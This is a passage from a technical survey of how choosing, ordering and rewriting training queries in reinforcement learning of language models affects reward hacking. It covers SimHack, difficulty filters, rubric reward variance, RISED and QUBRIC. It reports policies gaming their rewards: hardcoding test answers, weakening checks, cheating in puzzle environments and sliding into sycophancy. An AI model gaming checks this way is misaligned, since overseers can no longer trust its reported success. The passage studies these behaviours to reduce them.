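ByteDance kept part of this idea for *Seed1.5-Thinking*. Its researchers dropped open-ended queries whose reward rose by more than a set amount during an earlier model's training, for which they cite Shen and colleagues. They also dropped queries whose sampled responses all scored about the same. Filtering by the increase in reward avoids dropping a query just because the policy already answered it well, but it also removes queries on which the policy really improved a lot. The report explains that queries with large increases may be too simple or too common, and that training on them too much makes the policy stop exploring other kinds of response. It doesn't give reward hacking as a reason.

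In science and mathematics, the same team had human experts check the reference answer when strong models agreed with one another but not with it. Pre-PPO has no such step, so it can select a query that looks hard because its reference answer is wrong.

The coding-first order did not become standard at ByteDance. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model that also handles images, describes mixing open-ended and checkable queries in every batch. The model's developers used a small KL penalty on the open-ended queries to limit reward hacking, and no penalty on the checkable ones.

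The closest rubric-based method discards the lowest-scoring queries, which Pre-PPO would have kept. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each candidate query, scored the responses against the rubric and kept only queries with scores in a middle range. They dropped high-scoring queries because the policy had little left to learn from them, and the lowest-scoring ones because they might be noisy or badly written. Both teams may be right about their own data, since a low rubric score can also come from a bad rubric.

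Huang and colleagues also trained on checkable instructions first and creative tasks later, but they did so because training on both at once often lowered overall performance. Like Shen and colleagues, they treated unusually high rewards as a sign of hacking. They wrote an extra rubric that penalized the tricks they found, and they report that this allowed longer and more stable training.

*QUBRIC* provides a little direct evidence on harder queries under rubric rewards. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy on a harder selection of queries, it scored 35.1 on creative writing, compared with 39.5 for their usual selection. The harder set had fewer than half as many queries, though, so difficulty may not be the reason for the lower score.

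A filter applied once also goes out of date as the policy improves. In experiments on math problems with exactly checkable answers, *Learning-Zone Energy* (2026) compared one-time filters with a method that keeps choosing problems during training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the one-time filters raised average accuracy from 32.6% to between 34.1% and 35.3%, and continuous selection raised it to 37.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the one-time filters did slightly worse than no filter.

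Developers can make easy queries harder instead of discarding them. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (Kim, Ho and colleagues, 2026) does this by having a second model compare two rollouts for every query before each pass through the data. If the rollouts are equally good, the model adds a requirement to the query and matching criteria to the rubric. For example, it might add "in steps that a babysitter could follow" to the parent's question. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained this way averaged 52.0 on three instruction-following benchmarks, compared with 50.5 when trained on the unchanged queries. Adding requirements to randomly chosen queries gave worse results than adding them where the rollouts were equally good. The Pre-PPO experiments lack this kind of random control, though Kim and colleagues tested whether responses improved, not whether hacking decreased.

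## How the choice and order of queries affect when hacking begins: SimHack

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) measured hacking while changing the order of the queries but not the queries themselves. On average, hacking took nearly twice as long to begin with the four orders designed to delay it as with four ordinary ones. The experiments used coding RL with planted loopholes, not rubric rewards, so they show that order can matter but not how much it matters when a judge does the grading.

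### Coding problems with a planted loophole

The queries are 992 medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding. The policy earns the full reward if its code passes either a thorough set of tests or a weaker check. In most runs, the policy can influence the weaker check. In the others, the weaker check covers only the examples printed in the query.

Deng and colleagues label every rollout as correct, hacking or other. In the larger set of runs, an attempt to weaken the check counts as hacking even if the code also solves the problem, as it does in some responses. This is broader than the usual idea of reward hacking.

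The SimHack experiments included 325 training runs of two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, across 33 training recipes. A recipe specifies the starting model, the order of the queries, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per query. The onset of hacking is the first step at which half the rollouts hack. The onset varied a lot even between repeated runs of the same recipe, so one run without hacking is weak evidence that a recipe is safe.

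How often a model hacks before training isn't enough to predict when hacking begins, because reordering the queries moves the onset without changing the starting model or its initial hacking rate. The most common shortcut at the start also isn't always the one that spreads. In the smaller set of runs, plainly wrong code that happened to pass the examples was fairly common at first, but code that stored the example answers came to dominate even though it was initially much rarer.

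When everything else stays the same, a hack that starts out rarer spreads more slowly, but it is not necessarily harmless. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes small experiments in which a model with one billion parameters earned a hidden bonus for using a particular word. When the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, "midnight" appeared in 1.6% of them before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Ocean" started at 0.5% and took 44 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had almost reached half when training ended at step 100.

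### How the simulator works

SimHack simulates a training run without running the language model. For each query, it tracks the probabilities that a rollout is correct, hacks or does something else. Deng and colleagues estimate the starting values by sampling hundreds of responses per query before RL. The simulator then stores two scores per query, $z_{\text{correct}}$ and $z_{\text{hack}}$, which compare those behaviors with "other" on a logarithmic scale:

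$$p_{\text{hack}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{hack}}}}{1 + e^{z_{\text{correct}}} + e^{z_{\text{hack}}}}$$

Suppose the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, hacks 2% of the time and fails in some other way 68% of the time. If training raises $z_{\text{hack}}$ by 1, the hacking rate rises to about 5%. An increase of 3 brings the rate to 29%, and an increase of 4 brings it to 53%. With the increase of 4, the rate of correct solutions falls to 14%, although $z_{\text{correct}}$ hasn't changed. Hacking can therefore stay rare for a long time and then become common within a few steps.

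Leaving out a smoothing term, the simulator updates the scores like this:

$$\Delta_{t+1} = \Delta_t + \eta_t\,(A_t \odot \Delta_t + b_t)$$

Here $\Delta_t$ is how far training has moved both scores for every query by step $t$, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. At each step, $b_t$ moves the scores in some direction, while $A_t$ strengthens or weakens the existing shift ($\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication). Both depend on the rollouts sampled at that step, weighted by their advantages much as in GRPO.

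Each step usually trains on 16 queries, but the update changes the probabilities for all queries. The simulator has learned how strongly a correct solution or a hack on one query affects each behavior on every other query. The real policy also has these effects because it uses the same parameters for every query, and a trick it learns on one problem may work on hundreds of others.

### How accurate the predictions are

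Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same random order, and used it to predict the onset of hacking in the larger model under eight recipes. Two recipes used random orders, and the other six changed the learning rate, the number of rollouts or the order of the queries, for example by putting easy queries first. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, or about 23 steps for an onset at step 200. The rank correlation between predicted and real onsets was 0.85, where 1 would mean the simulator ranked all eight recipes correctly.

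For comparison, predictions of the onset from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, with a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulation did better, even though it was based on a smaller model, because five runs give a noisy estimate when onsets vary so much.

The 11.3% average makes the simulator look slightly more accurate than it is, because it includes the recipe with a low learning rate. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on that recipe, perhaps because hacking never reached half the rollouts in those runs. The simulator's average error on the other seven recipes is 12.9%. The simulator was also hardly better than the five real runs at predicting when the earliest fifth of runs would begin to hack, which is what a cautious developer would most want to know.

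The simulator needs little compute, however. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three runs of the larger model. At that rate, a developer could compare dozens of query orders.

### Changing only the order

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to pick four promising orders from a collection they had designed by hand to delay hacking. They then trained the larger model with these orders and with four ordinary ones: random, easy queries first, hack-prone queries first and hack-prone queries last. Hacking began 96.6% later on average with the chosen orders. The share of correct, honest solutions before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, so delaying hacking didn't make the code worse.

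This is good evidence that order can affect hacking, since all eight orders used the same queries. It is weaker evidence for the simulator, because none of the hand-made orders it ranked lower went through real training, and they might have done just as well. The 96.6% is also relative to an average that includes two orders one would expect to do badly, so the gain over a plain random order may be smaller.

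One of those two was easy-first, a common choice in RL. Hacking began earlier with it than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because easy-first leaves the hard queries for last, and correct solutions to those are too rare to compete with hacks. GRPO's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose one of 16 rollouts hacks and the other 15 fail. The hack's advantage is about +3.9, and training reinforces nothing else. If eight of the others instead solve the problem honestly, the hack's advantage is only about +0.9, and each honest solution gets the same advantage.

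Two results that do not concern hacking suggest that dropping the easy-first order may do little harm to quality. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) compared easy-first with random order on deductive reasoning tasks across several models, with both SFT and RL, and found no consistent advantage. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) found that going from harder to easier problems could help the policy keep exploring, although progress on the harder problems sometimes stalled after the switch.

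### Queries from which hacking spreads

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to estimate how much a rewarded hack on each query raises the hacking rate on the others, and ranked the queries by this effect. The top three are different programming problems, but the sampled responses all take shortcuts. One stores the answers for three inputs and returns zero for everything else.

Deng and colleagues report no training run without these queries, so we don't know whether removing them would delay hacking. A fair test would compare removing them with removing the same number of random queries. The benefit might be small if the policy soon learns the same trick on another problem.

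*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) helps explain why hacks can spread more easily than honest skill. It uses 64 multiplication queries and plants extra answers that particular groups of queries share. The correct answers to different queries have almost nothing in common, so learning one barely helps with another. But when a planted answer works on every query, each success reinforces the same response. In this toy setting, sharing suppressed hacking in some cases and amplified it in others.

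Hacking can also spread between different kinds of task. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to game coding tasks raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training it on sycophancy raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. This model was trained specifically to hack, so the effect would probably be weaker in ordinary training. Still, the result suggests that a developer who mixes coding and open-ended queries should check for hacking on both.

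Something similar could happen with rubrics, because a vague sentence that a judge mistakes for a list of warning signs would fit the answer to almost any medical question. But in SimHack a rollout is either correct or a hack, whereas a response graded with a rubric can earn some points by meeting criteria and others through judge error. Correct answering and hacking therefore compete less directly under a rubric, so the order of the queries may matter less.

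### Harder tasks and more hacking

The result for easy-first orders suggests that difficult queries encourage hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on five existing models without training them further. The models played Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle in an environment with planted ways to cheat. Each game had five difficulty levels. For example, Wordle allowed six guesses at the easiest level and two at the hardest, while the Tower of Hanoi went from three disks to seven.

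In most combinations of model and game, cheating became more common as the game got harder. Each model played only ten games per level, so the individual rates are rough, but the overall pattern is fairly convincing. Longer games give a model more time to look around, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because the harder versions of Wordle are shorter. The rules didn't always say which files were off limits, so some of the cheating may have been curiosity. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them less common but didn't stop them.

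Cheating became less common when the hack was harder to find. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) reports a similar result from RL on math problems with a planted hint. The policy took longer to exploit the hint when decoding it required more steps, although it eventually earned nearly the maximum reward in every version. The difficulty of the honest solution therefore matters relative to that of the hack.

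Repeated failure may be one reason models start to hack. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) found a pattern in a model's internal activity that distinguishes stories about tasks going badly from stories about tasks going well. On coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, this pattern grew stronger in Qwen3.6-27B during the ten turns before the model cheated. Partly suppressing the pattern lowered the cheating rate on one task from 97% to 39%, and the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the pattern was about as strong in runs that failed honestly as in runs that cheated, so failure doesn't lead to cheating in the same way in every model.

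Hacking can also enter the training data before RL begins, when the model writing the SFT examples fails to solve a problem. In *Countdown-Code*, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote these examples and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a real solution. About 1.2% of the examples contained such cheats, but after SFT on the examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned during RL to hack on 96% of problems. It did not learn to hack without that SFT.

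### What "difficult" means in each experiment

These findings seem to contradict Shen and colleagues, who chose low-scoring queries because they considered them both harder and less prone to hacking. But the two groups measure difficulty differently. For Roth and colleagues, a task is difficult when honest success is rare. For Shen and colleagues, a query is difficult when the reward model gives the policy's response a low score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* has a simple formula that helps to separate the two:

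$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The judge's score $J$ is the true quality of the response, plus a bonus $B$ from the judge's biases, plus noise. Roth and colleagues made $r_{\text{true}}$ harder to earn. Pre-PPO selects queries with a low $J$, which requires both $r_{\text{true}}$ and $B$ to be low. The numbers below are invented and leave out the noise:

| Query | True quality | Bonus from bias | Score | Would Pre-PPO keep it? |
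|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, judge hard to fool | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | No |
| Easy, judge easy to fool | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | No |
| Hard, judge hard to fool | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| Hard, judge easy to fool | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | No |

Both findings can be true because Roth and colleagues studied hard tasks with an available hack, as in the last row, and Pre-PPO discards such a query once the policy has found the hack.

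The experiments at Prime Intellect suggest another way to reconcile the findings. The model wrote short texts that had to meet requirements such as "exactly five sentences" and "no commas", and it earned a hidden bonus for the word "silver". Programs checked the requirements, so this wasn't rubric RL with a judge, but a score averaged over several requirements looks a lot like a rubric. The queries stayed the same and only the scoring changed:

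| How the requirements were scored | Score on the requirements | Steps until half the responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest one counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

Hacking spread faster when the real task was either too easy or too hard. Nearly every response then gets the same score on the requirements, so GRPO mainly reinforces differences in the bonus. The table gives only one onset per scoring rule, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance. If the pattern holds, Shen and colleagues may have benefited from dropping queries that were too easy, while Roth and colleagues saw the effect of tasks becoming too hard.

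Making queries harder by adding requirements can also speed up hacking. In the same experiments, Prime Intellect added a rule against the letter "v", which should have discouraged the word "silver". Instead, "silver" spread faster, apparently because the rule made the rest of the task so hard that the score on it stopped improving.

### What an experiment with rubrics would need

To decide between these explanations, a rubric experiment would have to separately vary how often the policy can genuinely satisfy the rubric and how easily it can fool the judge. Researchers could sample responses from the SFT baseline, have a panel of stronger judges grade them, and use the scores to sort the queries into easy, medium and hard sets. The medium set is essential because comparing only easy and hard queries would miss the pattern that Prime Intellect found.

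Measuring how easily a policy can fool the judge is more difficult, because training may uncover weaknesses that early responses don't reveal. To help with this, the researchers could plant a bias by training on each set twice, once with a bonus for a feature that the policy often produces by chance and once with a bonus for a rare one. If hacking begins because honest success is rare, it should begin earlier on the hard set than on the medium set under both bonuses.

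Another pair of runs could test Pre-PPO's rule directly. One would train on queries that the training judge scored low, and the other on random queries that the panel rated equally hard. If training on the low-scoring queries still led to less hacking, their difficulty could not be the reason. All the runs would need the same SFT baseline, domain, number of queries and random ordering. They would also need several repeats, because the onset of hacking varied so much in SimHack. It would make sense to test easy-first and other orders only after these runs.

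The experiment would also need a new definition of onset, because a response that earns some points honestly and others by mistake is neither fully correct nor entirely a hack. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training judge credits and a stronger judge rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate, it covers all the criteria and not just the newly credited ones. The researchers would still have to choose a threshold for onset, and in one of the runs with a planted bias, reasonable thresholds put it anywhere between steps 301 and 443.

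A perfect measure of judge error would still miss hacking that comes from an incomplete rubric, which Mahmoud and colleagues found even with their strong judge. The experiment would therefore also need evaluators who compare the policies' responses to the same test queries without seeing the rubric.

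## Choosing queries by what they can teach: pass rates, reward variance and RISED

Deng and colleagues kept every coding problem and changed only the order. Developers who train on checkable problems often drop some queries altogether, usually those the policy always solves or never solves. On both kinds, every rollout earns the same reward, so GRPO's advantages are zero. For the rest, the value of a query depends on how often the policy succeeds. If the reward is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, its variance is

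$$\text{Var}(R) = p(1-p)$$

The variance is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero at 0% or 100%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation narrows these differences but doesn't remove them. The average size of the advantages becomes $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 1 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.6 at 10%. *Learning to Reason at the Frontier of Learnability* (2025) calls $p(1-p)$ the learnability of a question.

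### Dynamic sampling and difficulty filters

The standard filter in RLVR is dynamic sampling, described in *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. At each step, the training code samples 16 rollouts per query, discards every query whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, and samples more queries until the batch is full again. Discarding these queries changes little by itself. The benefit comes from replacing them with queries the policy can learn from. Otherwise, the useful part of each batch would shrink as the policy learned to solve more queries in all 16 rollouts.

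The ByteDance team trained Qwen2.5-32B on about 17,000 math problems. Dynamic sampling was the last of several changes to the training method, and it raised the score on AIME 2024, a math competition, from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any change, but the team tested each one only in combination with the earlier ones.

*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the clearest gains from filtering itself. It proves that reward variance approximates the learning signal from a query. Its method drops queries with very high or very low pass rates, then refills the batch. Average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose by 4.2% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 4.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. The filtered runs overtook plain GRPO with fewer than half as many updates.

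A larger comparison found no such advantage. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on math, logic and science problems under 13 different rules for using the data, with 12 runs per rule. Plain GRPO with uniformly sampled queries raised average accuracy by 7.76 points. None of the eight rules for selecting or reweighting rollouts differed clearly from it, including one that kept a query only if the policy solved it in two or three of five attempts.

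That rule is stricter than DAPO's, and Liang and colleagues discarded usable groups without refilling the batch. Refilling may still help, though it requires more sampling. But their experiment has far more repeated runs than most work in this field, and it also shows how much the choice of test matters. When they ranked nine of the rules on six mostly mathematical benchmarks and again on all twelve, the two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.33). The gains reported for DAPO and *Online Difficulty Filtering* were measured only on math tests.

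It's also hard to measure a pass rate accurately. If the policy solves a query 10% of the time, eight rollouts will all fail about 43% of the time. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeatedly listed the math problems that a small model solved at most 10% of the time. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, two such lists shared only 63% to 73% of the problems that appeared on either. They estimate that 90% agreement would take about 242 rollouts per problem. A filter based on a few rollouts will therefore discard many hard queries by chance.

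*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects to dynamic sampling for a related reason. If the policy solves a query 2% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group fail about 72% of the time, so the filter usually drops a query the policy might have learned from. The paper argues for sampling such queries more often instead. *ReNCE* (2026) also favors hard queries. It keeps those on which at least half the rollouts fail, which worked better than dropping only the ties.

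Even when a hard query's rewards vary, the policy may learn little from it or learn slowly. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, Chen, He and Zhao (2026) found that the policy barely improved on about half of the hard problems with at least one correct rollout. Giving it more correct rollouts did not close the gap. They suspect that what the policy learns on other problems doesn't carry over to these. When Chakma and colleagues repeated the experiment with one of the models, it did improve on these problems, but at roughly a third of the rate for the other hard ones.

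### The variance of a rubric reward

With a pass-or-fail reward, the pass rate determines the variance. A rubric's pass rate doesn't, because it averages over criteria as well as rollouts. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the policy writes eight responses:

| What the eight responses pass | Pass rate | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| All pass the same four criteria | 40% | 0 |
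| All pass four criteria, but not the same four | 40% | 0 |
| Half pass two criteria, half pass six | 40% | 0.2 |

A pass-rate filter can't distinguish these queries. *QUBRIC*, for example, keeps queries with pass rates between 20% and 50%. That range includes all three queries, even though GRPO learns nothing from the rubric on the first two.

The general formula shows where the spread comes from. Let $v_k$ be criterion $k$'s share of the total weight, $g_k$ be 1 if a response earns that criterion's points and 0 if not, and $p_k$ the share of responses that earn them:

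$$\text{Var}(R) = \sum_k v_k^2\, p_k(1-p_k) \;+\; 2\sum_{j<k} v_j v_k\, \text{Cov}(g_j, g_k)$$

Each criterion contributes its own pass-or-fail variance. The covariance between two criteria is positive when responses that meet one also tend to meet the other. In the last row of the table, suppose all responses pass the same two criteria and the better ones pass four more. Only those four vary, so the other six contribute nothing. The variances of the four add up to 0.01, and their covariances add another 0.03 because the four always pass or fail together. The total variance is 0.04, so the standard deviation is 0.2.

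*RuACT* (2026) sorts criteria in this way after eight responses, into unreachable, informative and saturated ones. The researchers used the medical queries from *Rubrics as Rewards* and an untrained Qwen3-4B. Even with 64 responses per query, only 21% of the unreachable criteria were met at least once. But when the researchers added the missing criterion to the query, responses met it 91% of the time, up from 1%. The policy could meet these criteria but rarely did so without being told to, so dropping such queries would remove something it could learn.

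In the second row of the table, the responses differ but their totals don't, which can be a fault of the scoring rather than the query. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the total with an estimate of quality based on which criteria a response meets, using a method from educational testing. A network predicts how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad ones. Even when every criterion was treated as separating them equally well, the estimate broke the tie in 83% of tied pairs on medical queries and 39% on science queries. Trained with the full method, Qwen3.5-4B met 1.7 percentage points more criteria than when trained with the usual weighted sum, averaged over four datasets, though each result comes from one training run.

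An alternative to filtering queries by pass rate is to select them by the spread of their rewards. *RLPR* (2025) does this for a continuous reward that doesn't come from a rubric. It drops queries whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold that moves with the recent average, since a fixed threshold can become too strict or too loose during training.

Kim and colleagues used the variance of real rubric rewards to choose which queries to make harder. Choosing the queries with the lowest variance gave an average benchmark score of 42.5, compared with 42.8 for random choice and 43.2 when a model compared two responses directly. These differences are small, and they provide no evidence that choosing by reward variance was better than choosing at random.

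### When the judge supplies the variance

Errors by the judge may be one reason. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) considers groups of eight correct rollouts and a grader that wrongly fails each rollout 5% of the time. At least one reward then differs from the others in 34% of groups, or in 57% if the error rate is 10%. If the grader wrongly fails only one rollout, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.47, so training strongly discourages a correct answer.

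With a rubric, the judge has many more chances to make such a mistake. If all eight responses meet all ten criteria and the judge independently misses each one 5% of the time, about 98% of groups will show some spread, so a filter that drops only exact ties would keep nearly all of them. The typical standard deviation would be about 0.07, so a threshold could remove many of these groups, but it would also remove queries whose responses have small real differences. An error rate of 5% is optimistic, since GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the reference panel on 17% of medical criteria in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. However, a judge that makes the same mistake on every response adds no variance.

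*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes updates noisiest on queries with low reward variance, other things being equal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of responses in experiments with a preference-based reward.

Selecting for high variance could also favor queries on which the policy has started to hack the reward. Suppose half the rollouts for the fever question look like response B and the other half add the vague sentence that a lenient judge credits. The rewards are then 0.375 and 0.75, and their standard deviation is about 0.19, the same as if half the rollouts had really listed the warning signs. Grading every response twice would expose random errors, but not this one, because the judge would probably accept the sentence both times.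 A stronger judge could check a sample of the high-variance queries before the policy trains on them.

### RISED: selecting queries by behavior

In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) from Apple and the National University of Singapore use a rubric to choose training data in a different way. In their October 2026 experiments, the rubric describes what the policy does, and the reward still comes from the environment. The results are therefore evidence about selecting queries with a rubric, not about rubric rewards.

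They trained one policy on three kinds of task: moving objects around a simulated household, shopping on a website and working with a database. Before the main training, language models examined example rollouts and produced a shared list of 59 behaviors, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating an action that has already failed. During training, each step has three stages:

1. The policy writes eight rollouts for each of 128 queries.
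2. Qwen3-32B labels the behaviors in every rollout, and the counts for each query's eight rollouts form a profile.
3. The training code picks 64 of the 128 groups one at a time, taking turns between the three environments.

At each turn it picks the group $g$ with the highest score:

$$\text{score}(g) = \text{sim}(\mathbf{q}_g, \mathbf{q}_{\text{all}}) - \text{sim}(\mathbf{q}_g, \mathbf{q}_{\text{chosen}})$$

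Here $\mathbf{q}_g$ is the group's profile, $\mathbf{q}_{\text{all}}$ is the sum of the profiles of all 128 groups, and $\mathbf{q}_{\text{chosen}}$ is the sum for the groups already picked. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two profiles, so it depends on the mix of behaviors, not on their number.

Suppose there are only two behaviors, searching and recovering from errors, with total counts of 8 and 6. The groups picked so far contain four searches and no recoveries. A group with two more searches scores 0.80 − 1.00 = −0.20. A group with one search and two recoveries scores 0.89 − 0.45, or about 0.45, so the code picks the second group.

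To check whether such profiles are informative, Wang and colleagues trained a policy only on shopping and tested it on other environments. The policy tended to improve more on environments whose profiles were closer to those of the shopping rollouts (rank correlation 0.60). Similarity between gradients, the parameter changes that training on each environment would make, predicted improvement less well (0.18). But the labeling model is shown whether each rollout succeeded, so the profiles partly reflect success as well as behavior.

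RISED also uses the labels for teaching. The policy rereads its own rollouts with descriptions of good behaviors as a hint, and training pushes its probabilities without the hint toward those with it. When bad behaviors are more common than good ones in an environment, the training code adds warnings about the three most frequent ones to that environment's next queries. The table gives the average success rate over the three environments, in percent:

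| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 64 random queries | 48.4 | 51.6 |
| All 128 queries | 51.5 | 57.9 |
| 64 with the highest variance | 52.3 | 56.1 |
| 64 with the highest variance, balanced across environments | 53.0 | 57.3 |
| RISED | 54.2 | 58.5 |

RISED beat random query selection by 5.8 and 6.9 points, but the random baseline generated half as many rollouts. It beat the best alternative by 1.2 points for one model and 0.6 for the other. Selecting by variance beat training on all 128 queries for the smaller model and did slightly worse for the larger one, so its main advantage may be that it needs fewer rollouts per update.

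The table doesn't separate the effect of selection from that of the hints and warnings. In further runs with the smaller model, removing either selection or teaching lowered overall performance. Selection mattered more for the household and database tasks, while teaching mattered more for shopping. These runs appear to have used one random seed each, so they are weaker evidence than the main results.

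In one run of 1,000 steps, 62.9% of the candidate groups had zero reward variance, as did a similar share of the groups that RISED selected. DAPO would have discarded all of these zero-variance groups. In about 40 of the 64 selected groups, the rewards did not distinguish between rollouts, so anything the policy learned from those groups had to come from the hints. On average, the selected groups had only 1.1 times the variance of the whole pool, compared with about twice for a selector that targets variance, so RISED does not simply filter by variance.

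With labeling, a step took 1.63 times as long as with 64 random queries, about as long as training on all 128. The labeling model also needed eight extra GPUs.

The labels don't set the reward, so the policy can't earn points by fooling the labeling model, and a missing behavior only makes some groups look more alike than they are. A developer training with rubric rewards could try the same kind of selection, but ordinary rubric criteria would be hard to use as labels. The criteria for a question about fever have almost nothing in common with those for a question about contract law, so the developer would need a shared list of behaviors in addition to the rubrics.

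## QUBRIC: rewriting queries so that they can be graded

RISED and the pass-rate filters choose among existing queries. QUBRIC, which Zhang and colleagues at Amazon and Georgia Tech published in June 2026, rewrites the queries. A model turns a broad question into a specific problem, and another step writes a rubric for that problem. Zhang and colleagues do both because they believe the query limits how good its rubric can be.

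### Why a broad query may get a poor rubric

A criterion can specify exactly what to check only if the query determines what a good response must contain. Queries such as "Explain machine learning" and "Tell me about children's health" have too many good answers for a rubric to list, so their criteria may end up vague. The rubric writer may also base the criteria on one imagined good response, so that other good responses lose points.

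Precise criteria don't always need a single right answer, though. The ban on aspirin in the fever rubric is precise and leaves the rest of the response open. A criterion can also list several acceptable answers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that requires a response to name any of the 2023 Nobel laureates in physics and lists all three. For *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 cases, and most of these criteria are about the reasoning in a response.

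But precise criteria for an open question can still be unfair. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) reanalyzed that test and concluded that the models' poor results came partly from the wording and coverage of the rubrics. It recommends that future tests allow more than one reasonable way to work through a case. The claim therefore seems right in a weaker form, namely that a determinate answer makes it easier to write criteria that are both precise and fair.

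There is good evidence that broad queries are common. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to classify 3,580 queries from five benchmarks, and it labeled 76% open-ended. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used the same model to classify queries from real conversations and found 26,070 open-ended and 8,817 closed.

However, a training rubric only has to grade the responses that the policy writes, and these may vary much less than the full range of good answers. Jiang and colleagues asked each of 25 models for 50 metaphors about time. The answers formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". A rubric might therefore cover most of a policy's responses, even if it could never cover everything a person might write.

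The evidence that open queries are harder to grade is mixed. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to each query and measured its openness by how much the responses differed. Judges disagreed on 12.1% of grades for the most closed quarter of queries and 17.6% for the most open quarter. The rank correlation between openness and disagreement was only 0.104, so openness explains very little of why some queries are harder to grade than others.

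Malaviya and colleagues found a clearer effect when they added missing context. For a query about a five-day trip to Switzerland, for example, the context might give the traveler's budget and interests. With context, model judges agreed more often on which of two responses was better, by about 3 to 10 percentage points, and people agreed more often by 3 to 5. These judges didn't use rubrics. The context also left room for many good itineraries, so some of the benefit of a rewrite may come from describing the user's situation, even if the query still has more than one good answer.

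### Vague criteria or one imagined answer

To see what kinds of criteria the two types of query produce, Zhang and colleagues read the rubrics for 50 original and 50 rewritten queries. The same model had written all of them. They sorted 422 criteria for the original queries and 244 for the rewritten ones:

| What the criterion checks | Original queries | Rewritten queries |
|---|---|---|
| A specific fact | 66.6% | 37.7% |
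| A chain of reasoning | 5.9% | 24.6% |
| A recommended practice | none | 13.9% |
| Structure | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| Completeness | 8.5% | 4.5% |
| That the response stays within its scope | 7.3% | 1.6% |
| Style | 5.7% | 3.7% |

Two thirds of the criteria for the original queries checked a specific fact. Only 14% were about completeness or style, where vague criteria would probably fall. Open queries therefore seem to lead mainly to rubrics that check for one imagined answer, at least with this rubric writer, which was told not to write abstract criteria.

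In one original query, a user asks for a form for editing a user profile, written with the web framework Angular. The rubric requires an interface with six named fields and a method called `getErrorMessage()`. The user asked for neither, and a working program without them would lose points.

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, call such criteria rigid because they demand something stricter or narrower than the query does. They treat this as a fault of the rubric, which suggests repairing the rubric rather than the query. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating and refining rubrics, does this with an "inverse test", which checks whether a response could answer the question correctly by another valid route and still fail the criterion. If so, the model drops the criterion or lowers its importance. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026)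 similarly discourages unnecessary criteria by comparing rubrics on synthetic pairs of responses. Repairs like these take less work than rewriting the query and preserve what the user asked, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether one would work as well.

### Tasks where many answers are good

Some tasks are valuable because they have many good answers. A parent who wants a new bedtime story every night would have little use for a model that always writes the same one. If developers rewrite every such request into a problem with a definite answer, they no longer train the policy to invent something.

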